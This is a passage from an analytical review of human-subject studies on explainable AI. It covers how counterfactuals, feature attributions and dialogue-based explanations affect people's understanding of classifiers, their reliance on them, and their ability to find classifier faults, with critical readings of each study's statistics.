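Participants did worse on questions that the explanations did not answer. Counterfactuals had the best result, but only 39% of participants recognised that they could not infer the answer. The share was significantly lower for the other three formats. People who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were also more confident in their response than people who recognised that they could not.

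The misreading of counterfactuals is easy to reproduce with the invented lender. The nearest counterfactual is 5.5 more years in the job, so an applicant may conclude that time in the job counted most against them. That is true compared with the average applicant, but compared with a typical applicant who barely passed, low income counted twice as much as time in the job.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread, but their design allows another interpretation. Someone confused by an explanation may choose "cannot infer" for both statements, which is correct only for the statement about information the explanation leaves out. Counterfactuals could therefore have seemed less misleading partly because people found them harder to understand. Each format also had its own statements, so some of the differences may be due to the difficulty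 of the statements. These problems are less likely to explain the low scores for all four formats, since guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time.

### One question at a time

A dialogue could prevent some misreadings by letting people ask about what an explanation leaves unclear. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand a classifier better when they can ask questions, with the same information available either way. Their classifier was a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

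One group chose questions from a menu and read each answer in a chat window. The other group got all the answers at once in a written report, in the same order as the questions on the menu.

| Question about the current person | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Which features had the most and the least impact, and how strong was each one? | LIME |
| What would have to be different to switch the prediction? | DiCE |
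| What could change without altering the prediction? | Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the output stays the same |
| What happens if only this feature changes? | The classifier, with other values for that feature |
| How are this feature's values distributed? | Statistics about the data |

Participants first predicted the classifier's output for several people without help. In the learning phase they saw altered versions of these people, made a prediction for each, and then saw the classifier's output and the explanations. After each explanation they predicted the output for a slightly changed version of the same person. Finally, they predicted the outputs for the original people again, without explanations.

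The two groups performed about equally well at the start, but the dialogue group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, if ties count as half. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the classifier, in their confidence, or in their predictions during the learning phase.

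This is the best evidence that dialogue improves understanding, but the study's exclusions are an important weakness. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed only 107 (53 in the dialogue group and 54 in the report group). They excluded people who dropped out, failed attention checks or finished suspiciously fast. They also excluded anyone who justified a final prediction with "Work Life Balance", a random feature they had added that did not affect the classifier's output. Those people may have been inattentive, but they may also have misunderstood the classifier, and the study was meant to measure understanding. The similar group sizes do not suggest that the exclusions favoured one group, but they do not rule it out.

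The menu also limits what the result can show about conversation. People clicked on preset questions, so they could not ask anything else, and the system could not misinterpret what they asked. The benefit might come from having to decide what to ask, or from not having to read everything at once.

Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The first group asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single feature changed, and typically asked about the most important features first. Yet both groups rated the single-feature answers as the least useful. These patterns do not show that the questions caused the improvement, because better learners may ask more questions anyway. Still, the patterns are a reason not to remove an explanation just because users rate it poorly.

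A smaller experiment found no benefit from free conversation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports preliminary results comparing a language-model assistant with a fixed list of written questions and answers. People with the assistant answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, and people with the list answered 47% (p = 0.63). Guessing would give 20%. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only about 40 participants, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The two experiments may also be compatible, because if people benefit from taking one question at a time, the written list could already offer most of that benefit.

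### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations are often partly wrong. LIME can fit a curved boundary badly, and language models sometimes reverse a feature's effect when they describe SHAP values. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such errors affect forward simulation.

Baer and colleagues gave 200 people curves to sort into two classes, supposedly following an AI. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to tell which ones mattered. A heatmap, made to look like a feature attribution, highlighted part of the curve. They varied the position of the highlight so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that determined the class. Each participant saw only one level of correctness and made 20 predictions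 with feedback, then 20 without.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | Not stated |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People's predictions were significantly less accurate when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Explanations that were 70% correct were almost useless for prediction, but two in five people who saw them still felt that they understood the AI.

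Correct explanations did not help everyone either. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near 50%. Of these 23, only 12 could name the pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to state the rule, since an abstract curve is hard to put into words.

Baer and colleagues did not use a real classifier, which let them set the correctness of the heatmaps exactly. However, they tested only one kind of error, a highlighted area in the wrong place. The results suggest that the heatmaps hardly helped below some threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, but Baer and colleagues cannot say where it lies. Such a threshold may not apply to a list of loan features, and is even less likely to apply to a counterfactual, which either changes the class or does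 not. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it does not show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

### Why the results conflict

One reason is that some studies test people while they can see the explanation and others test them afterwards. The table includes the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues on ranges in loan explanations.

| Study | Comparison | Explanation visible during the test? | Result |
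|---|---|---|---|
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Ranges or single values | Yes | Large advantage for ranges |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Rules in view or from memory | Varied | 11 to 15 points better in view |
| Röber and colleagues, true price | Intervals or no explanation | Yes | Small advantage for intervals |
| Röber and colleagues, model's prediction | Intervals or no explanation | No | No significant difference |
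| Warren and colleagues | Counterfactuals or no explanation | No | 4.6 points better with counterfactuals |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Dialogue or full report | No | Advantage for dialogue |

People predicting a classifier's output can sometimes read the answer off an explanation that shows a range, if they can still see it. Without the explanation, they have to remember what they saw in earlier cases and combine it into a general idea of the classifier. Most explanations of single outputs help little with this. Testing people with the explanation visible is reasonable for a loan officer who will always have it on screen, but the result is weak evidence of what an applicant will remember next year.

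The results also depend on what counterfactuals are compared with. For the alcohol app, they did better than no explanation but no better than another kind of explanation. Warren and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which several kinds of explanation helped people predict what a system would do, but counterfactuals were not clearly better than the others. Mindlin and colleagues gave both of their groups counterfactuals, so their experiment compared ways of delivering explanations and did not test whether counterfactuals work.

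People also learn more easily from some kinds of data than others. In a trial run with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues used diabetes data in which every feature was a number. The students struggled to remember thresholds that changed from patient to patient, so the main study used income data with mostly categorical features. Warren and colleagues likewise found that people learn features with two values more easily. The advantage of dialogue might therefore be smaller for a credit score that depends on numbers like income, debt and years in the job.

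Self-reports are a poor substitute for any of these tests. People felt they understood the classifier best when they had the least control over the counterfactual search. Dialogue improved people's predictions without changing how well they thought they understood. In an earlier study of a simulated insulin app, reviewed by Warren and colleagues, contrastive rules made people feel they understood the app better but did not help them predict it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy somewhat when the explanations were fully correct, and hardly at all when they were not. A person's sense of understanding is therefore least informative when the explanation is wrong, and the person usually cannot tell when that is the case.

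## Do people notice when the classifier is wrong?

A loan officer who uses a classifier's output as advice has to decide whether to follow it, but doesn't need to predict it, because it is already on the screen. An explanation could help by exposing a bad reason behind the advice, but it could also make bad advice more convincing.

Overreliance means following the classifier when it is wrong. Anyone can avoid it by ignoring the classifier, so researchers also need to check whether people follow the classifier when it is right.

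### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong, and keeping to one's own judgement in the reverse case. To measure it, researchers ask for a person's own answer, then show the advice and let the person answer again. They can then calculate two rates:

$$\text{rate of right switches} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to right advice}}{\text{cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right}}$$

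$$\text{rate of right refusals} = \frac{\text{times the person refused wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong}}$$

Suppose a loan officer judges ten applications, and the advice is right for seven of them:

| Advice | Officer's first answer | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 1 |
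| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |

The officer made 3 of 4 possible right switches, a rate of 0.75, and 1 of 2 possible right refusals, a rate of 0.5. The advice raised the number of right answers from five to seven. A second officer who gave the same first answers but always adopted the advice would also finish with seven, with a switch rate of 1 and a refusal rate of 0. Accuracy alone doesn't show that only the first officer rejected any wrong advice.

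Neither rate counts the case in the last row, where the officer and the classifier made the same mistake from the start. The amount of reliance is not informative by itself either. Röber and colleagues found that interval counterfactuals led people to leave more estimates to the model, but the extra reliance is good only if the model's estimates were more accurate than the people's in those cases.

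### When an explanation can reveal an error

An explanation describes the classifier, so it can reveal an error only to someone who has information that the classifier lacks. Suppose the invented lender refuses two applicants with the same income, debt and time in the job. They get the same score, attributions and counterfactuals, even if one would repay the loan and the other would not. An officer who sees only these figures cannot tell which refusal is a mistake. Outside knowledge, such as one applicant's ten years in the same trade, could help.

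General knowledge is sometimes enough to spot a bad reason, such as the newsgroup classifier's use of the word "Posting". With a loan application, the reasons for a wrong decision usually look as sensible as those for a right one. Experiments in which lay people see the same table of data as the classifier are therefore a hard test for explanations. Experiments with doctors who can examine the patient's X-ray are a fairer test.

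### Dashboards, menus and a language model

He and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on reliance and conversational explanations. Their 306 participants, about three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning, judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants saw eleven features and gave a first answer, then saw the classifier's advice and could change their answer. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. He and colleagues chose the ten cases so that the advice was right in seven.

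Everyone got the advice, but the explanations depended on the group:

- One group received no explanations.
- A second group had a dashboard with a tab for each of the study's five explanation methods.
- A third group got the same explanations through a dialogue in which they picked questions from a menu.
- A fourth group had a version of the menu dialogue that steered them towards the features behind their own first answer.
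- The fifth group typed questions to a tool-calling agent built on GPT-4.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu dialogue | Steered dialogue | GPT-4 dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Rate of right switches | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Rate of right refusals | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
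| Average minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

When people without explanations had the right answer and the classifier gave wrong advice, they kept their answer more than half the time. All four groups with explanations kept theirs significantly less often, and the GPT-4 group did so significantly less often than the dashboard group. People with explanations switched from a wrong answer to right advice more often, but the overall difference (p = 0.026) was not significant at the 0.0125 threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

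Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The reason becomes clear if one works out how often people followed right and wrong advice. Let a be the share of right advice that people followed and b the share of wrong advice. Because seven of the ten pieces of advice were right,

$$\text{agreement} = 0.7a + 0.3b, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7a + 0.3(1-b)$$

Solving these equations for the averages in the table gives:

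| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu dialogue | Steered dialogue | GPT-4 dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Followed wrong advice | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |

Compared with people who saw no explanation, the GPT-4 group averaged about 0.8 more correct answers on the seven cases where the classifier was right and about 0.7 fewer on the three where it was wrong. The explanations made people follow the classifier more without making them better at telling when to follow it. Someone who followed every piece of advice would have scored 0.70, higher than any group's average.

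These percentages include cases where people agreed with the classifier from the start. They are a useful check on the rates of right refusals, because each participant saw only three pieces of wrong advice, so each person's rate is based on at most three cases. The GPT-4 group ranked last on both measures.

#### How far the results go

He and colleagues write in their abstract that dialogue gave people a better understanding of the classifier than the dashboard did. Their own test did not support this hypothesis. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the menu dialogues. They also compared the three features that each participant named as most important with SHAP's ranking, and the GPT-4 group matched it significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. (This is an imperfect measure of understanding, since someone might know what the classifier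 relies on and deliberately give weight to something else.)

The results only partly supported the hypothesis about trust. People with a dashboard or a menu dialogue found the system more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the dialogues had no significant advantage over the dashboard.

The GPT-4 results are the most striking but also the least certain. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study and recruited its members separately. People with the menu dialogues opened plots of a feature's general effect about 14 times on average, while people with GPT-4 did so fewer than 4 times and used SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if predictions more. The extra overreliance might therefore come from the different mix of explanations rather than from GPT-4's fluent wording. GPT-4 is also several generations old now, so the size of the effect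 may not apply to current models.

### An illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues think the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the same overconfidence that Kölmel and colleagues suspected in some of their students. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, explain in detail how the devices work, and then rate themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices.

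The argument from the loan experiment is that people explored several explanations, came to feel they understood the classifier, and so trusted advice they should have questioned. The main evidence is correlational. People who rated their understanding, the explanations or their trust more highly tended to agree with the advice more often and correctly reject it less often.

A general tendency to trust technology could produce the same correlations. Trusting people may give higher ratings and follow more advice, without one causing the other. He and colleagues measured this tendency and found that it correlated with higher ratings of understanding, more agreement and fewer correct refusals of advice.

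The GPT-4 group's ratings are also a problem for this account. If people overrely on a system because they feel they understand it, the GPT-4 group, which overrelied most, should have felt that it understood the system best. Instead, it rated the system as slightly less understandable and predictable than the other groups that received explanations did, although the difference was not significant.

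There may also be simpler causes. The dialogues required people to view at least two kinds of explanation for each case, which may have suggested that they should take the advice seriously. People who have spent an hour on ten loan applications may also be too tired to question the advice.

An experiment could use Rozenblit and Keil's method to test whether an illusion of understanding causes the overreliance. After using the dialogue, half of the participants would write down how the classifier reaches its decisions, or predict its output for a few new applicants, before judging more cases. If the illusion is the cause, these participants should rate their own understanding lower and correctly reject the classifier's output more often. If only their ratings fell, the cause is probably something else.

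### Counterfactuals in stroke rehabilitation

The loan experiment combined several kinds of explanation, so its results do not show what counterfactuals contributed. Lee and Chew (2023) tested counterfactuals more directly in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. They expected counterfactuals to reduce overreliance, because thinking about what would change an output might make people examine it more critically.

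Seven therapists and ten students with no experience in rehabilitation watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how far each survivor could move and whether the survivor made up for weakness with other movements, such as leaning back. They gave their own assessment before seeing the output of a neural network. In one condition, a chart showed the three features that SHAP ranked highest. In the other, participants also read counterfactuals from DiCE, which described how the joint angles would have to differ for the network to give another score. Everyone made eight assessments in each condition, and the network was right in three of the eight.

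This is how many more outputs participants rejected when they had counterfactuals:

| | Therapists | Students | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra rejections of wrong outputs | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| Extra rejections of right outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 | 24 | 29 |

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. With counterfactuals, participants followed the network in 39 fewer of the 85 decisions where it was wrong, a drop of 46 percentage points. But they also rejected it in 10 more of the 51 decisions where it was right, a rise of 20 points. The 21% is the difference of 29 as a share of all 136 decisions in each condition.

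Which of these two effects is larger depends on how often the classifier is right. If people kept rejecting outputs at these rates, the benefit would disappear with a classifier that is right 70% of the time, as in the loan experiment. Above that, counterfactuals would do more harm than good. The network in this study was much more accurate in its original tests than in the cases Lee and Chew selected, so the net gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

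Another result casts doubt on the size of the effect. Lee and Chew also compared each group's performance before and after seeing the output, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses. When the network was wrong, therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points with the feature chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. Students' scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively. These differences of about 6 and 4 points seem too small to match 39 extra rejections in 85 decisions. Part of the gap in rejections may have existed in people's first assessments, before they saw any explanation.

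The students lost more than the therapists in both conditions, which fits the idea that people need their own knowledge to resist wrong advice.

Participants gave the system with counterfactuals an average trust score of 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the system with only the chart. Since the network was right in 37.5% of cases, Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals helped people estimate its accuracy. Participants may also have just disliked the system with counterfactuals more. They found it less useful and more frustrating, and took 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. The counterfactuals were written as text, which one therapist thought could be confusing. Confusion would also make people reject more outputs, both right and wrong.

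### Text and heatmaps for chest X-rays

A larger clinical study found the opposite problem with text. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge chest X-rays. All had training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, a classifier suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases.

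Each participant judged 20 images under each of four conditions. The classifier's suggestion came with no explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the image influenced the suggestion, a written explanation, or both. A language model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the written explanations. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

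Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people who saw only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. Yet participants liked the text best and the heatmap least. They also estimated that the model with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text.

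Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. These ratings don't measure faithfulness to the model, and an explanation can contain medically true statements even when the classifier's output is wrong. In one case, the classifier wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated the explanations highly. Participants who saw these explanations agreed with the wrong suggestion more often than those who saw none.

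When the suggestion was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, people were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the suggestion than without an explanation. A poor explanation that used a heatmap, with or without text, helped people notice a wrong suggestion but also made them doubt a right one. Text alone had less of this effect because people tended to agree with the suggestion even when the text contained errors.

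The combination of text and heatmap worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the suggestion, beating text alone by 7.1 points and a heatmap alone by 4.5. But a developer cannot count on this match. More medically accurate explanations would help when the classifier is right, but they would also make its mistakes more persuasive.

Kayser and colleagues preregistered their study and recruited far more clinicians than Lee and Chew did, so their evidence is stronger. But the effects are modest, and the main p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons. The study did not include counterfactuals or dialogue, but its results are relevant to any system that turns explanations into fluent text.

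### Four styles of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, compared counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation in a loan task. Their 288 participants formed six groups. One group had no classifier. Another saw the classifier's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy in testing. Each of the other four saw this information and either SHAP values, three similar past applicants, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals from DiCE. Participants judged eight practice cases with feedback, then eight more without it. The classifier was right in five of these last eight, although its stated accuracy was 83%.

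Cau and Spano expected SHAP values to produce the highest accuracy, but they did not. They conclude in the abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the p-value was 0.0149, above their threshold of 0.01, and they found no significant differences between pairs of groups. The experiment therefore did not establish that any style of explanation was better than another.

Cau and Spano also analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. They report that when the prediction was right, counterfactuals made people rely on it more but tended to make them less accurate. Both cannot be true, because with only two possible answers, agreeing with a right prediction is the same as being right. Their statistics more likely mean that counterfactuals made little difference when the prediction was right and helped people when it was wrong.

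This would support Lee and Chew, but it would also be surprising. The baseline appears to be the group without a classifier, so people would have judged those cases better with wrong advice and a counterfactual than with no advice. Cau and Spano did not plan this analysis to test a hypothesis, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The classifier's confidence had a much clearer effect. When it was high, the odds that people agreed with the prediction were about 3.4 times as great as when it was low. People also found the high-confidence cases easier. But two of the three wrong predictions in the main session had high confidence, so this information made people more likely to agree with some of the mistakes.

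Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values. Cau and Spano also tested whether people who enjoy demanding mental work benefit more from explanations, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them and the other participants.

### The average effect across studies

These experiments are hard to combine just by reading them because they differ in their tasks, their participants and the accuracy of their classifiers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between two answers, and the comparison was between separate groups of people. This excludes designs like those of Lee and Chew and of Kayser and colleagues, where every participant tried each condition.

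Haag measured effects in standard deviations, a unit that makes different tasks comparable:

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, compared with no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first effect is moderate. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with advice and explanations would be more accurate about 64% of the time. For the second comparison, the figure is about 53%, barely above the 50% that would mean no difference. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, an effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice and very little from the explanations.

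Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. Compared with advice alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the average to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. A test for publication bias showed no sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

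Haag also compared types of explanation:

| Type | Effect compared with advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but this does not show that they are better than counterfactuals. The three types did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and the wide interval for counterfactuals is consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm. Haag also counted anchors as counterfactuals, although anchors describe what keeps an output the same.

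Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. For example, counterfactuals might help someone exploring what a classifier does but slow down someone who has to make a quick yes/no decision. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it because it did not measure fit.

The meta-analysis also measured only accuracy. An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations make people follow both right and wrong advice more often, so the gains and losses cancel out. They nearly did in the experiment by He and colleagues. The second possibility is more worrying because the losses would grow if the classifier became less accurate, for instance after a change in the economy.

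### Ways to reduce overreliance

One common remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts quick, automatic agreement. He and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which found that such features can reduce overreliance. But answering first is not enough. Participants in the loan and stroke experiments did so, and many still gave up right answers when they saw wrong advice.

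#### Evidence for and against

Most explanations describe why the classifier gave its advice, so they support that advice. A proposal called evaluative AI would instead give people evidence for and against the decisions they are considering. The steered dialogue in the loan experiment was an attempt to do this. Participants named the three features behind their first answer, and the dialogue then encouraged them to look at how the classifier treated those features.

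The steered dialogue made no significant difference to trust or reliance. The rate of right refusals was 0.26, compared with 0.23 in the ordinary menu dialogue, and the rate of right switches was 0.52, compared with 0.60. This is weak evidence against the general idea, because the dialogue included no arguments against the classifier's advice. It compared the person's reasons with the classifier's, and someone who sees a difference may conclude that the classifier is right. A stronger test would present the best cases for approval and refusal side by side, perhaps without showing which one the classifier recommends.

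#### Counter-explanations when trust is high

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a remedy called a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why the advice might be wrong. Showing one every time could make people reject good advice, so the system shows it only when a person reports trust above 8 out of 10. The threshold came from the observed relationship between people's trust and their overreliance.

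In almost all settings tested, these counter-explanations reduced overreliance and improved the accuracy of final decisions. They also reduced total inappropriate reliance, which includes rejecting correct advice, so the fall in overreliance was not just a general loss of confidence in the system. Conversely, showing supporting explanations to people with low trust made them less likely to reject correct advice.

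The method doesn't require the system to detect its own errors, which makes it more practical than a warning about individual errors. But it needs an up-to-date measure of trust, and asking a loan officer for a rating after every application would soon become tedious. Officers might also learn to dismiss the counter-explanations if most of them were about good advice.

#### Using confidence to decide when to give advice

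Cau and Spano discuss a different approach, which is to compare the person's confidence with the classifier's. If the person is more confident, the system could hold back its advice or give it only on request. If the classifier is more confident, the system could show its advice at the start.

This would work only if both kinds of confidence were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Cau and Spano suggest training people first, by having them judge cases alone and showing them how their confidence compares with their results. The classifier's confidence needs the same check, because a system that relied on confidence in their loan task would have pushed people to accept the classifier's answer in two of the three cases where it was wrong.

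## Correcting the classifier

A loan officer who overrules a bad refusal helps one applicant, but the classifier will still refuse the next applicant with the same data. Preventing that requires finding out what the classifier is doing wrong and then changing it, usually by retraining it on different data or changing the features it uses.

### Finding a fault by changing one feature

If a decision changes when only the applicant's postcode or name changes, the classifier depends on that feature. Judging whether this dependence is a fault requires knowledge of lending and the law.

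An attribution list can hide such a fault. Suppose a second invented lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above on this formula:

score = 0.7 − 1.0 × district − 0.5 × missed payment

"District" is 1 if the applicant's postcode is in a certain district, and "missed payment" is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment. Otherwise, each is 0. Half of all applicants live in the district, a fifth have missed a payment, and the two features are unrelated. The data also include the applicant's nearest bank branch, which the formula does not use. Everyone in the district has the same nearest branch, and nobody outside the district has that branch as their nearest.

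An applicant from the district who has missed a payment scores −0.8. The observational version of SHAP cannot separate postcode from branch, because knowing one reveals the other, so it splits the credit between them:

| Feature | Attribution | Score if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −0.4 | −0.3, still a refusal |
| Postcode | −0.25 | 0.2, an approval |
| Nearest branch | −0.25 | −0.8, still a refusal |

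The list puts the missed payment first, although only a different postcode would have led to approval.

The interventional version of SHAP gives postcode −0.5 and branch 0, so it would expose this fault. But training could also have produced a formula with a weight of −0.5 on each feature, which fits the data equally well. Both versions of SHAP would then divide the attribution between them, and the counterfactual test would fail too, because changing only the postcode would leave the score at −0.3. The tester would have to change postcode and branch together. An unchanged decision after changing one feature is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores that feature.

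### Do developers find faults they don't expect?

A developer who tests the postcode already suspects it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know what to look for. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. They planted such signals in images, for example by pasting a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of everyone who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a classifier had learned to use a signal, they added the signal to other images and counted how often the class changed:

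$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\left(h(x \text{ with signal}) = j \mid h(x) \neq j\right)$$

Here j is the class that had the signal in training. A classifier counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if its scores for all signals and classes were below 0.1.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". Some participants knew about the possible spurious signals and others did not. These are the median ratings:

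| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty classifier, but the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and the concept-based explanation tended to reject it. In a separate computational test, attribution heatmaps highlighted the tag even for classifiers that did not rely on it, so a developer could try to fix a fault that does not exist.

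*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods do this. A good score would not show that developers using the method notice these signals.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals or dialogue, and no equivalent study of either appears to exist. In the dialogue experiments described earlier, people looked up answers, predicted outputs or judged cases, but did not search for a planted fault. Dialogue may have the same weakness as the explanations in Adebayo's study, because a developer has to suspect the hospital tag before asking about it. A counterfactual search could change the tag even if the developer does not suspect it, but for images it may instead spread tiny changes over the whole picture.

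#### Automating the search

Software can instead propose which features a classifier may be wrongly relying on. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. In a standard training set, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A classifier trained on this data may or may not use that pattern.

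Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that can check any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and a second set of data has to confirm the result.
3. A language model edits sentences to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. The pattern's program and another language model check the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the classifier relies on the pattern.
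4. The system retrains the classifier's last layer on a sample in which each confirmed pattern is equally common under every label.

The third step confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT but only six for a related model, RoBERTa, which did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction. Retraining raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test set designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words. For sentiment classifiers, the system confirmed no patterns, and retraining on the unconfirmed ones did not help. These results are good evidence that counterfactual edits can separate a pattern in the data from a fault in the classifier. The study had no human participants, so it does not show that developers would find more faults by using counterfactuals themselves.

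### Editing the explanation

In explanatory debugging, a user corrects the explanation directly and the classifier updates at once. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a program that does this for *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). It looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. A bar chart shows how strongly each word counts towards each folder. Users can add or remove words, drag a bar up or down, and undo any change.

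The classifier estimates how likely a word n is in a folder c:

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Dragging a bar up raises p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words that occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, including two occurrences of "goalie". The probability of "goalie" is then (1 + 2)/(10 + 40) = 0.06. If the user raises p for "goalie" to 10, the probability becomes (10 + 2)/(19 + 40) ≈ 0.20. The program increases p as more labelled messages arrive, so that new data do not gradually outweigh the correction.

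In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had learned from ten messages. Forty could label messages and edit the explanation. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages.

| | Explanation and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score, small set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
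| F1 score, all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

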